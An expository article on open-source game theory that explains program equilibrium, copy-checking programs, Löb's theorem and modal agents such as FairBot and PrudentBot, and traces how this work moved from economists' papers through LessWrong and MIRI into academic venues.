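# From provability-logic modal agents to academic open-source game theory

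## Programs that read each other's source code

Open-source game theory is the study of games between agents that can inspect each other's workings. In the simplest case, the agents are computer programs, and each receives the others' source code before choosing an action. Economists began writing about such games in the 1980s. Between 2010 and 2014, writers on LessWrong (an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence) and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, brought in methods from mathematical logic. The subject has since moved into peer-reviewed journals and conferences. Most of this work starts from the question of whether two programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a game where ordinary players have a strong incentive not to.

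### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates it with caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both prefer two caps to one. Each decides whether to keep their own cap or hand it over. Whatever the other does, each is better off keeping their own. So both keep their caps, although both would have preferred to swap.

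In the general version, two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The worked examples here use the same payoffs as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
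| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better by one unit either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Repeating the game a known number of times does not produce cooperation. Both players will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

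The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the name "superrationality" to an informal argument for cooperating anyway. The argument is that two equally rational players in the same position will reach the same answer, so each is choosing between 3 for both and 1 for both. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) traces the argument back to Anatol Rapoport in 1966, and it remains controversial.

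Howard replaced the players with programs rather than try to settle the matter for people, which would have meant addressing free will and backwards causation. He assumed that each player knows the other's algorithm, instead of assuming that each knows the other to be rational. He credits this idea to the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. (A Gödel number is a number that encodes a program or formula.) *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that Binmore himself did not think this made cooperation rational.

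### Program games and program equilibrium

The definitions now in use come from Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*. Take any ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, as the base game. In the program game built on it, each player submits a program. Each program takes the source code of the other programs as input, and its output is an action in the base game or a set of probabilities over actions. The players then receive the base game's payoffs for those actions. With two players who submit programs p₁ and p₂, player i receives

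uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where p₁(p₂) stands for the output of p₁ when it receives the text of p₂.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, in which no player gets more by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. The programs still choose their actions simultaneously, and neither sees the other's action. But when a player switches programs, the opponent's program stays the same while its input changes, so the opponent's action may change too. The dominance argument doesn't apply here because it held the opponent's action fixed.

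Programs can also run forever, and then the game has no outcome. Tennenholtz avoids this by using a small programming language without loops, in which every program halts. Alternatively, Oesterheld allows a program that never halts to be treated as if it had defected.

### The copy-checking program

The simplest program that achieves cooperation compares its opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Later papers call it CliqueBot or Cooperate with Copies. Tennenholtz derives it from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

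Suppose Row and Column both submit the copy-checking program. The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Row submits any other program, Column's program finds a mismatch and defects. Row then gets 1 by defecting, 0 by cooperating, and 1 − q on average by cooperating with probability q. Row therefore gets at most 1 by deviating, which is less than 3. The same holds for Column, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and its outcome is mutual cooperation in a single round.

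Letting programs read each other's source code adds equilibria to the game but doesn't remove the bad one, mutual defection. If both players submit DefectBot, the program that always defects, neither can do better by switching to another program, because the opponent will defect anyway.

Howard uses a small tournament to show how the copy-checking program fares in a mixed population. His payoffs are slightly different. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Five copies of the copy-checking program and five of DefectBot each play everyone else once. Each DefectBot scores 9, because all nine of its opponents defect. Each copy-checking program scores 13, with 2 from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five DefectBots. A population of only copy-checkers would also resist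 a small group of invaders, because almost all of the invaders' opponents would defect.

Such a program has to compare the opponent's text with its own, but it cannot store its own text as a constant, because a program is always longer than any text stored inside it. Howard's solution is to write the instructions twice, once as instructions and once as a quotation. The instructions check that the opponent's text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. Howard's appendix implements this in 37 lines of BASIC: 18 lines of working code, the same 18 lines stored as data, and an END. The code goes through its stored lines twice, comparing them first with the opponent's working code and then with the opponent's data.

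A quine is a program that can reproduce its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem, a general result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can obtain its own source code and perform any computable task on it. Most later papers therefore assume that each program receives its own source code along with its opponent's, and Oesterheld notes that one can get the same results without this assumption.

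Several people discovered the copy-checking program independently. As his paper was going to press, Howard learned that R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld credits McAfee and Howard with the first demonstrations, followed by Ariel Rubinstein in a 1998 book on bounded rationality and then by Tennenholtz. The academic work is therefore a quarter of a century older than the work on LessWrong, and the economists and computer scientists who did it had other purposes in mind.

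One might object that two players with the same program are really one player, so there is no Prisoner's Dilemma between them. Howard has two answers. Programs could compare only their subroutines for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and so recognize each other even if they differed in every other respect. One could also write two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves. I find the second answer hard to get around, because P and Q's cooperation can't come from their being identical.

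### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The same device works far beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. To say how far, Tennenholtz uses the minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible. For player 1 in a two-player game it is

v₁ = min over s₂ of max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, s₂),

where s₂ ranges over the opponent's strategies, including random ones, and a₁ over player 1's actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the best response is always to defect. Against an opponent who cooperates with probability q, defecting pays 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q. The opponent makes this as small as possible by setting q to 0, so the minimax value is 1.

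Tennenholtz's folk theorem is that the payoffs reachable in program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and give every player at least their minimax value. Payoffs are feasible here if the players can produce them by randomizing independently. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call this "feasible without correlation" to distinguish it from cases where the players can all condition on the same coin flip.

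The proof extends the copy-checking program. All players submit the same text, which contains a table listing each player's strategy if all the texts match and each player's strategy for punishing each of the others. Each program compares the others' texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its assigned strategy. If player i's text is different, it plays its part in holding player i to the minimax value. A lone deviator gets at most the minimax value, which is no more than the agreed strategies would give it.

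The theorem also permits unequal outcomes. Suppose Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time. Row averages 1.5 and Column averages 3.5. Both averages are above 1, so the theorem applies, and a simple program produces this outcome when both players submit it. The program defects if the two texts differ. If they match, it cooperates when playing as Row and flips a coin when playing as Column. Row would prefer the equilibrium that gives each player 3. But once Column has submitted this program, submitting anything else gives Row at most 1, so Row does best to submit it too. No program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma can give a player less than 1, because any player can guarantee that much by submitting DefectBot.

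Game theorists have long known similar "folk theorems" for repeated games, where the threat of punishment in later rounds sustains cooperation now. A program game has only one round, but programs can punish each other within it because they read each other before they act. The program-game result is so general that it doesn't help the players choose among a very large number of equilibria, and they have to choose the same one because the construction only works if everybody submits the same text.

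### One added space

The copy-checking program fails to cooperate with trivially different versions of itself. Howard already noticed that anyone can add spaces to one line of his BASIC program, change the stored data to match, and get a new program that recognizes only itself. When the two versions play each other, both defect. Each player gets 1 instead of 3, although both wanted to cooperate and wrote essentially the same program. Translating the program into another programming language has the same effect. A population of such programs therefore splits into cliques that cooperate internally and defect against programs that differ in trivial ways.

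An obvious fix is to give the program a list of acceptable texts. Barasz and colleagues grant that this helps somewhat, but the people writing the list then have to decide who deserves cooperation, and the program cannot cooperate with a partner they did not anticipate. Howard suggested comparing subroutines, which shortens the text that has to match but still requires an exact match. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, defined a "kinship-recognizing program", which cooperates with similar programs as well as with exact copies. He proved that such programs exist, given a computable relation that settles which programs count as kin, but someone still has to supply that relation. Ideally, programs would count as kin if they behaved the same way, but no program can decide in general whether two others do.

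It is difficult to make a program cooperate with more opponents without making it exploitable, meaning that it sometimes cooperates with an opponent that defects. CooperateBot always cooperates, so stray spaces in an opponent's source code don't change its move, but it gets 0 against DefectBot.

### Running the opponent's program

A player cares about how the opponent will act. The program could find out by running the opponent's code, with its own code as the input, and then copy the resulting action. Differences in spacing and variable names would no longer matter. This program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, and a player who wants it to cooperate has to submit a program that cooperates with it.

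The plan fails when both players adopt it. To find out what Column's program does, Row's program runs it. Column's program begins by running Row's program, which runs Column's program, and so on. Each run waits for the result of the next, and because there is no last run, neither program ever halts.

Howard saw the regress and concluded that the rules of his tournament would need a time limit. A time limit makes the programs halt but does not make them cooperate. If two programs each run the other for N steps and defect when they have no answer by then, both will run out of steps and defect. Cooperating on a timeout would be worse, since an opponent could stall until the limit had passed and then defect.

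Simulation does work if one side has more computing power. Howard imagines a program on a fast computer that always has time to predict its slower opponents, and that always plays what it predicts. A slow program facing this opponent chooses in effect between 3 for both and 1 for both, so it should cooperate. But for any such predictor one can write another with a larger N that predicts it in turn, and Howard observes that the hierarchy has no top. Two programs on the same level are back where they started. (A much later repair lets each program skip the simulation and cooperate with some small probability, so that the chain eventually ends.)

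Another approach is to ask which outcomes are consistent with both programs' rules, without running either program. Barasz and colleagues discuss one such proposal, *Program equilibrium* by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), which looks for fixed points of strategies that depend on each other's outputs. Two programs that copy each other have two fixed points, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If one program copies and the other does the opposite, there is no fixed point. Barasz and colleagues object that the approach does not amount to an algorithm, because it gives several answers in some cases and none in others. They use a theorem about proofs to choose between cooperation and defection.

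### Proofs about programs, and Löb's theorem

A proof can show how a program will behave without anyone running it. For example, it's possible to prove that a program that doubles whole numbers never returns an odd number, without testing every input. A program could therefore search for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and act on what it finds.

The usual setting for such proofs is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. PA can be used to reason about programs because Gödel numbering encodes programs, formulas and proofs as numbers, which turns claims about them into claims of arithmetic. "Program A cooperates with program B" becomes a sentence that PA may or may not prove. So does "there is a proof of P in PA", which logicians abbreviate as □P and read as "P is provable". The formula □P is a sentence inside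 arithmetic, about which PA can itself prove things, whereas PA ⊢ P is our assertion, from outside PA, that PA proves P.

Sentences can refer to themselves much as quines do. By the diagonal lemma, for any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Barasz and colleagues use the lemma to give their agents, which are formulas of arithmetic, access to their own code.

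Löb's theorem is then the following:

**If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.**

In words, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P outright.

If PA is consistent, it cannot prove in general that what it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it proves "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it proves anyway. If it proved this conditional for 0 = 1, for example, it would also prove 0 = 1. Almost everyone finds this strange at first, because anyone who believes that PA proves only truths will accept the conditional for every P. It holds even when P is false, since a false P then has no proof.

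The case of 0 = 1 is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to saying that 0 = 1 is not provable, which means that PA is consistent, and a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency. Nor can it prove that any other sentence is unprovable, since an inconsistent system proves every sentence and such a proof would therefore establish that PA is consistent. This matters for programs that act on proofs, because showing that such a program will not find a proof, and so will defect, often requires a stronger system. Barasz and colleagues use PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

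The standard proof of Löb's theorem needs three facts about □:

- (a) If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. A proof is a finite object, and PA can check it.
- (b) PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Put a proof of A → B together with a proof of A, and the result is a proof of B.
- (c) PA ⊢ □A → □□A. This is fact (a) again, but now as something PA itself can prove.

Assume that PA ⊢ □P → P. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence S that is equivalent, provably in PA, to "if S is provable, then P":

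PA ⊢ S ↔ (□S → P).

The rest is bookkeeping. Each line is something PA proves.

1. S → (□S → P), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. □S → □(□S → P), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 2 by (b).
4. □S → □P, from line 3, because (c) supplies □□S whenever we have □S.
5. □S → P, from line 4 and the assumption that □P → P.
6. S, because line 5 is exactly what S is equivalent to.
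7. □S, from line 6 by (a).
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

The assumption appears only once, at line 5. In ordinary mathematics, one rarely has a proof of "if P is provable, then P" without already having a proof of P. But a programmer can make a sentence of this kind true by design. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. When it plays against a copy of itself, it searches for a proof that the copy, which runs the same code, cooperates, and finding that proof makes both of them cooperate.

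## FairBot and modal agents, 2010–2014

### Newcomb's problem and a puzzle about proofs

FairBot came from writers whose main interest was decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. On LessWrong, much of that interest centered on Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a player can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box holding $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Because the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Yet players who take one box leave with $1,000,000, and players who take both leave with $1,000. The problem resembles a program game because the predictor's move depends on how the player decides, just as a program's move can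 depend on its opponent's source code.

Two decision theories developed on the forum recommend taking one box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed timeless decision theory, and another contributor, Wei Dai, proposed updateless decision theory. Roughly, an agent following either theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere at once, including in the predictor's calculations. Both theories began as informal ideas, and several forum members tried to turn them into programs they could prove theorems about.

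One of them was Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich who posted as cousin_it. His post *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) begins with a puzzle about a program that knows its own source code and checks every proof up to some enormous length. If the program finds a proof that it returns 1, it returns 1. Otherwise it returns 0. Some commenters expected it to return 0, since it seems to need the answer before it can find the proof. Slepnev argued that it returns 1. The code guarantees that the program returns 1 if there is a short enough proof that it does, and Löb's theorem turns a guarantee of that form into such a proof.

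In Slepnev's harder puzzle, programs A and B each search for a proof that A returns the same value as B, and cooperate if they find one. He meant this to formalize Yudkowsky's rule: cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. He concluded that A and B would cooperate even if different people had written them, using different proof systems. He had been studying the logic for four days and called his proof tentative.

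Slepnev did not know at first that economists and computer scientists had come up with copy-checking programs before him. In *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* (2012), he reported coming across Tennenholtz's work by accident, but he knew of no academic work on cooperation through Löb's theorem. He began writing up his results as a paper and posted sections as *Loebian cooperation, version 2* (2012). These sections define a set of programs, any two of which cooperate. They depend on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Slepnev stated but did not prove. The paper remained an unpublished draft.

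### The workshop in Berkeley

MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the project based on conversations with its contributors, picks up the story in December 2011, when Slepnev had just posted a formal model of updateless decision theory developed with Vladimir Nesov, a computer science student in Moscow. Its programs had access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program halts, and the model took one box in Newcomb's problem. In February 2012, Nisan Stiennon, a mathematics student at Stanford, used the same approach to prove cooperation in Peano Arithmetic (PA).

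Part of this work was about avoiding spurious proofs. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10, and it finds a proof that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It will then take the $5, which makes the conditional true because its first half is false. Nesov's remedy was the "chicken rule": whenever the program proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action. A sound proof system therefore can't prove in advance that the program won't take a given action.

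These posts encouraged Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician then working in Madison, to formalize timeless decision theory. His first attempt was an agent later named Masquerade. Slepnev found a fatal flaw in it that came from Löb's theorem, and LaVictoire repaired the flaw by letting Masquerade move between proof systems of different strengths. Slepnev also insisted that the work needed an optimality result. LaVictoire came up with a criterion, and a month later noticed that Masquerade failed it.

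MIRI held a workshop in Berkeley in April 2013, where LaVictoire gave a tutorial on Masquerade. The participants' attempts to modify it led to the general notion of a modal agent. Two Google engineers, Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that works out how any two modal agents play against each other. LaVictoire later wrote that the group had found nothing better than Masquerade until it had this program. Near the end of the workshop, Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, came up with PrudentBot.

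LaVictoire posted a preprint on LessWrong that June. In December, Benja Fallenstein, a graduate student at Bristol, found that the preprint did not adequately show that two modal agents' actions depend only on the formulas that define them, and supplied a repair. The paper by Barasz and his five co-authors appeared on arXiv in January 2014. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), a shorter version with LaVictoire as first author and Fallenstein among the co-authors, appeared at a workshop of that year's AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. It keeps FairBot and PrudentBot but leaves out the general theory of modal agents and the obstacles to finding a best one.

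### Two FairBots with different code

FairBot's rule is

FairBot(X) = C if and only if PA proves that X(FairBot) = C.

FairBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself, by Löb's theorem. But exact copies can cooperate just by comparing texts, so the more important case is two FairBots, FB₁ and FB₂, that different people wrote in different ways. Let A be the sentence "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂" and B the sentence "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁". As before, □A means that PA proves A, and ∧ means "and". PA proves each of the following lines.

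1. □B → A, and □A → B. Both follow from the source code: FB₁ cooperates if there is a proof of B, and FB₂ cooperates if there is a proof of A.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), which combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof that both programs cooperate contains a proof about each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each program's search finds the proof about the other, and both cooperate.

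The argument only requires that PA can prove line 1, which it can for any faithful implementation of FairBot's rule, so the two programs' texts don't need to match. LaVictoire and colleagues illustrate the difference with the two earliest copy-checking programs. Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee defined his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other, whereas a FairBot in BASIC would cooperate with a FairBot in McAfee's notation.

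PA can prove that a proof search succeeds but not that it fails. No chain of reasoning in PA therefore leads from one FairBot's defection to the other's, even though mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation, since two programs that both fail to find a proof will both defect. The outcome is reversed if the programs search for proofs of defection instead. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* (2024) describes RaifBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. Although RaifBot looks more generous than FairBot, two RaifBots defect against each other, because Löb's theorem applies to "if there is a proof that RaifBot defects, then it defects" as it did to cooperation.

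### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

FairBot cooperates with a program X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

This also makes a pair of FairBots a program equilibrium. If Column submits FairBot, no program Row submits can defect while Column's cooperates. Row's best remaining outcome is mutual cooperation, which Row can get by submitting FairBot too.

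Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues observe that both systems need only contain a common system in which the Löb argument works, provided the common system can prove that both contain it. The two systems may even contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent will cooperate with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

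The second of these FairBots is no longer safe, however, because one of its axioms, that PA is inconsistent, is false. Suppose the opponent cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and otherwise defects. In reality this opponent always defects, but FairBot's system proves that it cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets 0. The system is consistent if PA is, so consistency is not enough to protect FairBot here. It would be enough if the opponent were an ordinary program that always halts, because PA can prove what such a program does by tracing its run, and a consistent system that contains PA cannot also prove the opposite.

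### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, though it could get 4 by defecting, since CooperateBot always cooperates. People disagree about whether a program *should* take advantage of CooperateBot, but the workshop's participants wanted one that did. They also wanted it to be unexploitable and to cooperate with itself and with FairBot. Masquerade met most of these requirements but did not cooperate with the original FairBot.

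PrudentBot meets them all. It cooperates with X if and only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent) proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The requirement about PA keeps PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason as with FairBot. CooperateBot fails the requirement about DefectBot because it cooperates with DefectBot, and a sound system will not prove otherwise. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 4.

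The DefectBot test needs PA+1 because FairBot has to pass it. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, it does not also prove that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation then fails, and FairBot defects. Because this argument depends on PA being consistent, proving that FairBot defects takes a stronger system than PA, and PA+1 is strong enough.

Once FairBot has passed this test, PrudentBot's behavior toward it depends only on whether PA proves that FairBot cooperates. PA can verify that FairBot has passed, because the proof in PA+1 is finite and PA can check it. So each bot cooperates if the other provably cooperates, and the five-line proof works as before. PrudentBot also passes its own DefectBot test, so it cooperates with itself. The test can also use a system much stronger than PA+1, such as PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent.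 A stronger system lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents, and the requirement that PA prove the opponent cooperates still protects it.

With the payoffs from the first section, the four programs do as follows. Each cell gives the payoff to the program on the left.

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
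| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Against each of these opponents, PrudentBot does at least as well as any other program in the table.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot act only on what is provable about their opponents' actions. Barasz and colleagues call such agents modal agents, after modal logic, which adds operators such as "necessarily" to ordinary statements. Here the operator is □, read as "PA proves that". Its logic, called GL after Gödel and Löb, includes Löb's theorem and the rules for □ used to prove it. If GL proves a general statement about □, PA proves every instance of it for particular sentences of arithmetic.

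The definition is as follows. An agent X is modal if there are a formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) = C ↔ φ(Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C).

The formula can use □ and the usual connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if"), but every statement about Z's actions must be inside a □. X's action therefore depends only on what PA can prove about Z's actions. Each agent also has a rank. If X has rank 0, its formula can refer only to how Z acts toward X, while at higher ranks it can also refer to how Z acts toward agents of lower rank. This prevents circular definitions.

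In the table below, p stands for "the opponent cooperates with this agent" and q for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". The symbol ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true, ⊥ for one that is always false, and ¬ for "not".

| Agent | Cooperates if and only if | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | 1 |

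PrudentBot's formula expresses the test in PA+1 using only PA. In it, ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, that is, that PA does not prove a falsehood. So □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) means that PA proves "if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot", which is equivalent to PA+1 proving that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

### Fixed points

When two modal agents meet, each one's action depends on what is provable about the other's. Substituting one formula into the other gives an equation in which an action appears on both sides. For a FairBot against an exact copy, the equation is

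p ↔ □p.

The fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees that such equations have solutions. If every p in φ(p) is inside a □, there is a formula ψ without p such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). A companion theorem shows that any two solutions are provably equivalent, so the equation determines a single outcome. For p ↔ □p the solution is ⊤, so the FairBots cooperate.

The □ is essential because without it an equation can have two solutions, as p ↔ p does (true and false), or none, as with p ↔ ¬p. Both cases caused problems for the earlier approach of van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge. ContrarianBot, from *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, defects if it proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. Against itself, its equation is p ↔ ¬□p, and the solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. So ContrarianBot cooperates with itself precisely because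 PA cannot prove that it does.

### Working out a match world by world

Kripke semantics, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke, gives a way to solve these equations by filling in a table. Imagine a row of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every statement about an agent's action is either true or false at each world, and one rule governs the box:

□P holds at a world if P holds at all lower worlds.

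World 0 has no worlds below it, so every statement of the form □P holds there, including □⊥. World 0 therefore represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1 and above, □⊥ is false. The value of □P at a world depends only on the values of P at the worlds below it, so one can fill in the table from left to right without circularity.

For modal agents, the table also shows what each proof system can prove. PA proves the statements that hold at every world, and PA+n proves those that hold at every world from n upward. An agent's action may change over the first few worlds but eventually stops changing. The agent really takes that final action, because PA and every PA+n are consistent, whereas each low-numbered world represents a situation in which one of them isn't.

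| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Real action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |

Two FairBots both cooperate at world 0, where everything is provable. At world 1, each cooperates because the other cooperated at world 0, and both continue to cooperate at every later world.

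Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at world 0 for the same vacuous reason. It would cooperate at world 1 only if DefectBot cooperated at world 0. DefectBot doesn't, so FairBot defects at world 1 and every world above it. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot because the row begins with a C, but PA+1 can because every later entry is a D.

PrudentBot takes one world longer to settle against CooperateBot. The first half of its formula, □p, always holds because CooperateBot cooperates everywhere. The other half is □(¬□⊥ → ¬q). The conditional inside is true at world 0, because ¬□⊥ is false there and a conditional with a false antecedent is true. It is false at world 1, where ¬□⊥ is true and CooperateBot still cooperates with DefectBot. At world 1, □ depends only on world 0, so PrudentBot cooperates. From world 2 on, □ also depends on world 1, so PrudentBot defects.

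If PrudentBot used PA for both of its tests, the same method shows that FairBot would fail the DefectBot test from world 1 onward. That test would be □¬q, which holds at a world only if FairBot defects against DefectBot at every lower world, and FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Real action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot with PA only, against FairBot | C | D | D | D | D |
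| FairBot against PrudentBot with PA only | C | C | D | D | D |

Both programs end up defecting. PrudentBot with PA only also defects against itself, because it too cooperates with DefectBot at world 0.

One can also use the worlds to compare FairBot with Slepnev's 2010 program, which searched for a proof that the two players act alike. Without limits on proof length, the two programs play identically. Both cooperate at a world as long as the opponent has cooperated at every lower world. If the opponent first defects at world 5, both programs still cooperate there, since only worlds 0 to 4 count. From world 6 onward, both defect, FairBot because the opponent defected at world 5 and Slepnev's program because its own action differed from the opponent's there.

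Barasz and Herreshoff's program automates these calculations. It doesn't search for proofs, so it can quickly determine the outcome of a match in which the agents themselves would need an unlimited search.

### What a modal agent can tell apart

Modal agents respond only to their opponents' behavior. Two agents are behaviorally equivalent if PA proves that they act the same way against every opponent. Every modal agent treats behaviorally equivalent opponents the same, because its formula depends only on statements about how its opponent acts toward certain agents. Those statements are provably equivalent for the two opponents, and replacing a statement inside a □ with a provably equivalent one yields an equivalent formula.

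The copy-checking program is therefore not a modal agent. If someone adds a comment to its source code but leaves the text it checks for unchanged, the new version acts the same as the original against every opponent. Yet the original cooperates with itself and defects against the new version, because their texts differ. A modal agent can't make that distinction, which is an advantage for cooperation between independently written programs.

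Barasz and colleagues prove that no rank-0 agent can do the same job as PrudentBot, whose use of a third party, DefectBot, may seem clumsy. Any rank-0 agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot must also cooperate with CooperateBot. The proof uses the fact that a rank-0 agent X acts on a formula φ(p), where p is the statement that the opponent cooperates with X.

1. Against CooperateBot, p is simply true, so X cooperates if and only if φ(⊤).
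2. Against FairBot, p is equivalent to □(X cooperates with FairBot), because that is FairBot's rule. So X cooperates if and only if φ(□(X cooperates with FairBot)).
3. FairBot cooperates with X, so PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can check this proof, so it also proves □(X cooperates with FairBot).
4. PA therefore proves that □(X cooperates with FairBot) is equivalent to ⊤, and φ has the same value in both matches.

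An opponent that provably cooperates because X does looks the same to X as one that cooperates unconditionally. To tell them apart, X has to consider how they treat another agent.

### Why there is no best modal agent

Slepnev had pressed for an optimality result, but none is possible without restrictions on the opponents. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X, so no program gets the best available payoff against every opponent. Luca Anderlini and David Canning had published similar impossibility results for Turing machines in the early 1990s. Restricting the opponents to modal agents rules out opponents that single out a program by name, but three obstacles remain.

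TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 3 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets only 1, because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot and TrollBot therefore defects against PrudentBot. More generally, whenever two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another that does the reverse. So no modal agent can do at least as well as another against every opponent, unless the two behave identically.

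JustBot shows that no modal agent can make the right decision in every match, even if we ignore rewards and punishments for what it does in other matches. JustBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot cooperates under exactly the same condition, so the two are behaviorally equivalent and no modal agent can treat them differently. But they call for different responses. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text gets 3 from FairBot and exploits JustBot for 4, but no modal agent can exploit JustBot.

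WaitFairBot exposes a limit on how far ahead a modal agent can look. For a chosen number K, it cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. As a formula, with □ᴷ standing for K boxes in a row, this is

¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → p).

The first part is false at worlds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot defects at all of them against every opponent. With K = 2, it defects against CooperateBot at worlds 0, 1 and 2, then cooperates from world 3 onward. The move that persists is the one actually played, so CooperateBot gets 3. PrudentBot defects from world 1 onward because WaitFairBot defected at world 0. WaitFairBot therefore keeps defecting at world 3 and beyond, and both get only 1.

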